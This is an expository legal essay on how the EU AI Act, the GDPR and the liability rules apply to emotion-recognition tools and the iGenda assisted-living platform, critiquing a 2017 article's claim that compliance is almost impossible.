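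Much depends on what counts as an emotion. The Act's preamble gives examples such as happiness, anger and shame, and it excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Stress appears in neither group. The best guide is the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, in which the European Commission interprets "emotion" broadly. The Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress levels at work as a health or safety measure. Employers also may not measure anxiety from stress levels unless the stress creates a specific danger, such as when someone works with dangerous machines. Software to detect burnout or depression at work remains banned too. In practice, the Commission treats workplace stress monitoring as emotion recognition. It described the guidelines as non-binding in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence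 (AI) practices* (2025), and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour. The Commission includes the way someone types, so the pressure of a finger on a screen very probably counts too. Offers in a negotiation do not count, so the estimate of conflict style falls outside the ban. Pimenta's program also seems to fall outside it, as long as it estimates only fatigue. It could not be extended far, though, because the Commission's examples of forbidden uses include measuring employees' boredom.

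Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, which brings requirements such as human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's list of high-risk uses has a separate entry for dispute resolution, which covers AI that helps to interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, much as a court would. A stress gauge does none of this, but it is still high-risk because it is a form of emotion recognition. A tool that predicted what each side would get in court might fall under the dispute resolution entry.

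Article 50 also requires users of an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 changes did not delay it, as another law firm, Cobalt, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The secret sensing that the 2012 paper described as ideal would therefore now be illegal in the EU, even in a mediation unrelated to work.

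Consumer disputes raise a complication that the 2014 form does not cover. The customer is not at work, so a platform may measure her stress if it meets the other rules. The company's representative usually is at work, and the Commission's definition of a workplace includes virtual spaces. In the Commission's example, a call centre may track its customers' anger but not its employees'. A platform that followed this example would monitor only the customer, who is normally the weaker party, and give the mediator a one-sided picture. The simplest way to treat both equally would be to leave the sensors off.

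## Can such systems comply with European law, and who answers when they fail?

Costa and colleagues concluded in their 2017 article that it was "almost impossible" to change the core design of ambient assisted living systems (technology that helps elderly or ill people live at home) to comply with the law, and they wanted lawmakers to adjust the rules. iGenda strains those rules most by keeping data for years, profiling a named person and filling her calendar without asking her. All three problems look easier to fix than the article suggests.

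### Keeping everything

In a 2013 chapter, Costa and colleagues wrote that iGenda must permanently store all the information it receives. But since 1995, European law has allowed a controller to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. The same chapter quotes the Spanish jurist Pablo Lucas Murillo de la Cueva warning against the "perpetual appropriation of quite broad aspects of personal life".

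By 2017 Costa and colleagues accepted that iGenda should store data only while it is indispensable. But they objected that a reliable diagnosis depends on the patient's history, and that European rules, by limiting how long data is kept, let doctors respond only to immediate problems.

The rule sets no fixed period, so this objection misreads it. Under Law 67/98, Portugal's data protection commission set the period according to the purpose. If a cardiologist needs ten years of a patient's history, the controller may keep ten years of it, but may not keep data that the purpose doesn't require. A sensor that records a pulse once a second produces 86,400 readings a day, and a year later a doctor will probably want only a daily summary and the unusual episodes. The fall detector needs most of its readings only until the program has checked them.

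Yelshyna (2014), in *Segurança e Privacidade no Contexto de Ambientes Inteligentes*, had already proposed a workable scheme in which each kind of data gets a time limit based on its purpose. The system processes what it can in real time, then deletes or anonymizes the data. iGenda could do this and still keep a full medical history.

### A profile with a name on it

The authors defend identifiable profiles because a program that learns from anonymous data gives average results. Their argument against anonymity is sound, but data minimisation allows whatever data the purpose requires and does not demand anonymity. To learn that someone plays cards on Tuesdays, the program must link several records to the same person, but neither it nor the technician who corrects the entries needs her name.

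Pseudonymisation would meet both needs. The controller replaces the name with a code and keeps the key elsewhere. Costa and colleagues quote the GDPR passages that recommend this, but when they discuss the profile they consider only identified and anonymous data. Coded records would still be personal data, and a technician might recognise someone from her habits, but the code would reduce what insiders learn, and Costa and colleagues consider insiders the main risk.

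Deciding which facts belong in the profile is harder. The 2017 article treats profiling as part of the minimum that the platform needs to operate. But the platform's needs cannot determine which facts belong, because a designer can make any fact "necessary" by adding a feature that uses it. The controller has to start from a purpose that the user knows about, such as fall detection, which does not require a record of the music she likes.

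### Appointments nobody asked for

People also have a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. In 2013 Costa and colleagues wrote that legal scholars had recently begun to discuss this right, although it had been in Article 15 of the directive since 1995. The right is now in Article 22 of the GDPR and covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person.

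Most of iGenda's decisions are too minor to count. The user can ignore a suggested walk. Booking a check-up after a sustained decline in her readings is more serious, but she or the doctor can cancel it, and the doctor still decides on any treatment. According to the 2013 chapter, machines must not act by themselves in health matters. That principle is hard to reconcile with automatic booking, but it does leave the diagnosis to a person.

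Decisions that nobody sees are more worrying. If the program wrongly judges a month of readings to be normal, it books nothing, and no one may look at the readings. Being able to cancel a booking also protects these users less than most, since a person with memory loss may simply follow her calendar. A doctor's nominal approval is not always enough either. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily.

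Where Article 22 does apply and the decision uses health data, the controller generally needs the person's explicit consent and must let her have a human review the decision. iGenda could avoid most of the difficulty by proposing appointments for a nurse to confirm, and by sending the nurse a sample of the cases where it proposed nothing. This would take staff time and cause some delay, but emergency calls could stay automatic.

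### The proposed safeguards

Costa and colleagues mainly proposed data protection by design, together with an impact assessment before anyone uses the system. The controller sets out what data it will process, why, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce the risks. Costa and colleagues thought this would bring in questions from those people early enough to change the system. They suggested that the law might make assessments compulsory in some cases, which Article 35 of the GDPR, adopted the year before, already did. In 2018 Portugal's commission listed devices that transmit health data over a network among the cases that always need an assessment, so the developers of a system like iGenda would now have to carry one out.

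Law 67/98 also required controllers to keep health data logically separate from other personal data, for instance in a database with its own access rights. Costa and colleagues cite this rule, but iGenda is useful partly because it connects health data to the calendar, where poor readings lead to an entry that relatives can see. Separate databases achieve little if that entry reads "cardiology, 10:00". The software could show relatives the time and place, and show the reason only to the user and her doctor.

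iGenda's access log was mainly a security record for its operators, but Portugal's Law 58/2019, which replaced Law 67/98 and supplements the GDPR, requires controllers to notify people whenever someone accesses their health data. A user could therefore learn that a technician had opened her file on Sunday night. She might not read twenty notices a day, but a person she trusts could check a weekly list.

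The 2013 chapter also calls for technology that shows people what others do with their data, but it does not describe any. Yelshyna gives the example of "sticky policies", conditions that travel with the data. A hospital that received a user's blood pressure readings would also receive a machine-readable rule allowing the hospital to use them only for treatment and only until a certain date. Auditors could then check what the hospital did, and the user would have evidence for a complaint. The method works only if the recipient's software obeys the conditions, and it cannot restrict what a relative does after reading the data on a screen.

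### How strong is the verdict?

Costa and colleagues write that assisted living projects can follow current law, though they would lose features important to people's health. They then call compliance almost impossible, which is a different claim, because a system that complies with fewer features still complies. The important question is how much the user would lose. The article does not list the features that would have to go or compare iGenda with a version built to comply. Judging by the three problems above, the losses would be fairly small: old raw data, some of what technicians can see, and the speed of routine bookings.

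The article also quotes the GDPR's exception for health and social care. If a care provider ran the fall detection and health reports, it could rely on this exception instead of explicit consent. The article's pessimism is more convincing for the leisure profile, which would need valid consent from someone whose memory is failing.

Their closing summary makes the stronger claim that enforcing every rule would jeopardise the user's privacy and security as well as cripple the platform. They don't explain why privacy rules would harm privacy. Their closest argument is the point about diagnosis, which concerns health.

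Yelshyna's dissertation helps to explain why the 2017 article cites the wrong provision for data protection by design. The dissertation relies on the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2014, where the duty was in Article 23. The 2017 article also cites Recital 25 on consent, which became Recital 32, and places the limit on retention in Article 5(1)(c), which covers minimisation, instead of Article 5(1)(e).

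### Changing the law or building it in

FIDIS, the European research network, had also found existing law incompatible with ambient intelligence, but it was judging environments that profile people in every area of life. iGenda is an easier case because its user and doctor are known and its purposes can be stated in advance.

FIDIS proposed "Ambient Law", meaning legal rules built into the technology, and gave the example of a car that will not start if it detects a drunk driver. To protect their privacy, people would carry a device that shows them how their surroundings are profiling them. It would learn which cases they want to decide for themselves and handle the rest. FIDIS thought Ambient Law could protect privacy and prevent discrimination without holding the technology back, but admitted that the tools were largely theoretical and that rules written into devices might lack legitimacy.

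Yelshyna also looked to technology, but wanted stronger law as well. She pointed out that the 1995 directive did not clearly oblige designers and manufacturers to build privacy into their products, and that data protection authorities lacked the power to require it. The GDPR only partly closed this gap, because Article 25 binds controllers, while a recital merely encourages producers to take data protection into account. In the 2017 article, she and her co-authors instead called for law that accommodates new technology. Their argument would be more persuasive if they had named the rules they wanted to change.

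The EU is now revising the GDPR to reduce the burden on business. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus. One of its proposals would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that a company could treat records as outside the GDPR if it had no reasonable means of identifying the people in them. This might have benefited an analytics firm that received iGenda's coded sensor logs. A Council draft from June 2026 kept the change and added a safeguard, according to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states then decided to keep the existing definition. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the existing GDPR applies in full until they reach an agreement with Parliament.

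The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will probably matter more to a system like iGenda. It gives people the right to see who has opened their electronic health records and to restrict access. It also lets researchers apply for a permit to reuse health data, including readings from medical devices and wellness apps, without asking each patient, although patients can opt out. Novais and Andrade required new consent for every new purpose. Replacing that consent with an opt-out helps research but puts more of the burden on people who may not remember that they can refuse. Most of the regulation's rules apply from March 2027, and the main ones on patient records and research from March 2029 onwards.

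### Who is responsible for the data?

The 2017 article calls iGenda "the processor". Under the GDPR, a processor handles data on behalf of a controller, and software cannot be either. If a care company runs iGenda for its own clients and decides what the data is used for, the company is the controller. If a hospital decides this and hires the company to run the system, the hospital is the controller and the company is the processor. The hospital and the company can also be joint controllers.

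The mistake may come from translation, since the Portuguese term for a controller literally means the person responsible for the processing. The mistake matters because the controller has most of the duties the authors discuss, such as informing the user and building in data protection. A user who wants to complain needs to know which organisation is the controller.

### A fall during a power cut

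Costa and colleagues briefly discuss liability for failures in terms of "overlapping responsibilities". They say each service is responsible for its own part, so iGenda is not responsible for being unavailable while the electricity is off. They also say that nobody can currently attribute responsibility to machines or computer systems, and they hope to balance responsibility among everyone who makes decisions on the platform. They quote the AI researcher Mark Waser, who wanted ethical software to check its data and call in a human expert when something looks wrong.

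iGenda's provider should not have to answer for the power company's mistakes. But power cuts are foreseeable, and the authors warn that one could stop iGenda from registering an emergency. If someone lies on the floor all night because the alarm had no power, a court may well ask why it had no battery and why nobody warned the family that it was offline. The GDPR also requires controllers and processors to make their systems resilient and to restore access to data promptly after an incident.

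Under Article 82 of the GDPR, when several organisations share responsibility for harm from unlawful processing, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them. The organisations then divide the cost among themselves. This is much better for an elderly user than a rule that made each service liable only for its own part, because she could hardly work out whether the hospital or the software company had leaked her records.

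### Software that makes contracts

Andrade and Novais had studied responsibility for autonomous software well before iGenda. In 2004 Andrade, Novais and Neves, in *Issues on Intelligent Electronic Agents and Legal Relations*, asked how the law should treat contracts that software agents make without human involvement. For example, a shop's purchasing program might learn from past sales and order 4,000 umbrellas that the owner would never have ordered. They considered three ways to decide who has to pay:

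- If the program is a tool, the owner pays. The law treats the program's act as the owner's, much as it may hold people liable for damage that their cars cause. This protects the seller, but Andrade and colleagues thought it could be a terrible burden on users who cannot predict what the program will do.

- If the program is a legal person, it is bound by its own contract, and the owner's risk is limited. But a program can copy itself across many computers, so it is unclear which copy is the person, where it lives and what it would pay with. The authors suggested registration, a bank deposit and compulsory insurance.

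- If the program is a representative, it acts in the owner's name as an employee might. Portuguese law lets even a minor do this, provided the minor understands the transaction. The authors thought a program might foresee the consequences better than a minor, but the minor is a person in law and the program is not.

For the time being they favoured the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor's suggestion of setting up a company to use the program, so that creditors can sue the company and claim against its capital. In *Intelligent Contracting* (2007), Andrade, Novais and colleagues called liability the most crucial issue. They noted that Sartor's solution still treats the program as an object and binds the company by a consent that nobody can anticipate. They also considered a "hybrid" legal person made up of a human and a program. In *Contracting agents*, published the same year in the journal *Artificial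 Intelligence and Law*, they examined whether personhood and representation could work under civil law. They judged existing rules unfit and called for a new but realistic approach.

Portugal had just taken a position when the 2004 paper stated that European jurisdictions had not yet chosen a regime. Decree-Law 7/2004, from January of that year, applies ordinary contract law to contracts that computers conclude alone, and treats a programming error under the rules on mistake. Under this law, the shop owner would normally have to pay for the umbrellas, but could try to escape the contract by proving such an error. The law is close to the tool approach and deals with part of the burden that worried the authors.

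Sartor (2009) later argued in *Cognitive Automata and the Law* that the law can attribute knowledge and intentions to a program, and apply rules made for people to it, without giving it rights or duties of its own. The European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic persons" in 2017 but rejected legal personality for AI in 2020. The 2017 iGenda article is consistent with the 2020 position, since it leaves responsibility with people and organisations.

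### The new product rules

The contract papers dealt mostly with financial loss, whereas an undetected fall can injure or kill. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers such harm and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault, and it expressly counts software as a product.

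Several of its tests for a defect suit home monitoring. A court must consider the needs of the intended users, so a manufacturer cannot assume that people with memory loss will remember to charge a sensor. The court must also consider how other connected products may foreseeably affect the device and, if the device is meant to prevent harm, any failure to do so. The manufacturer of a fall alarm that misses a fall therefore has a weak defence, though the alarm is not automatically defective. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

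The directive would not cover iGenda while it remains a university prototype that nobody supplies commercially. It also excludes claims for a loss of privacy alone, which people would have to bring under the GDPR. It applies mainly to manufacturers, so it would rarely help against a care company that ignored a working alarm. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault against organisations that use AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family suing the care company would therefore have to rely on national law.
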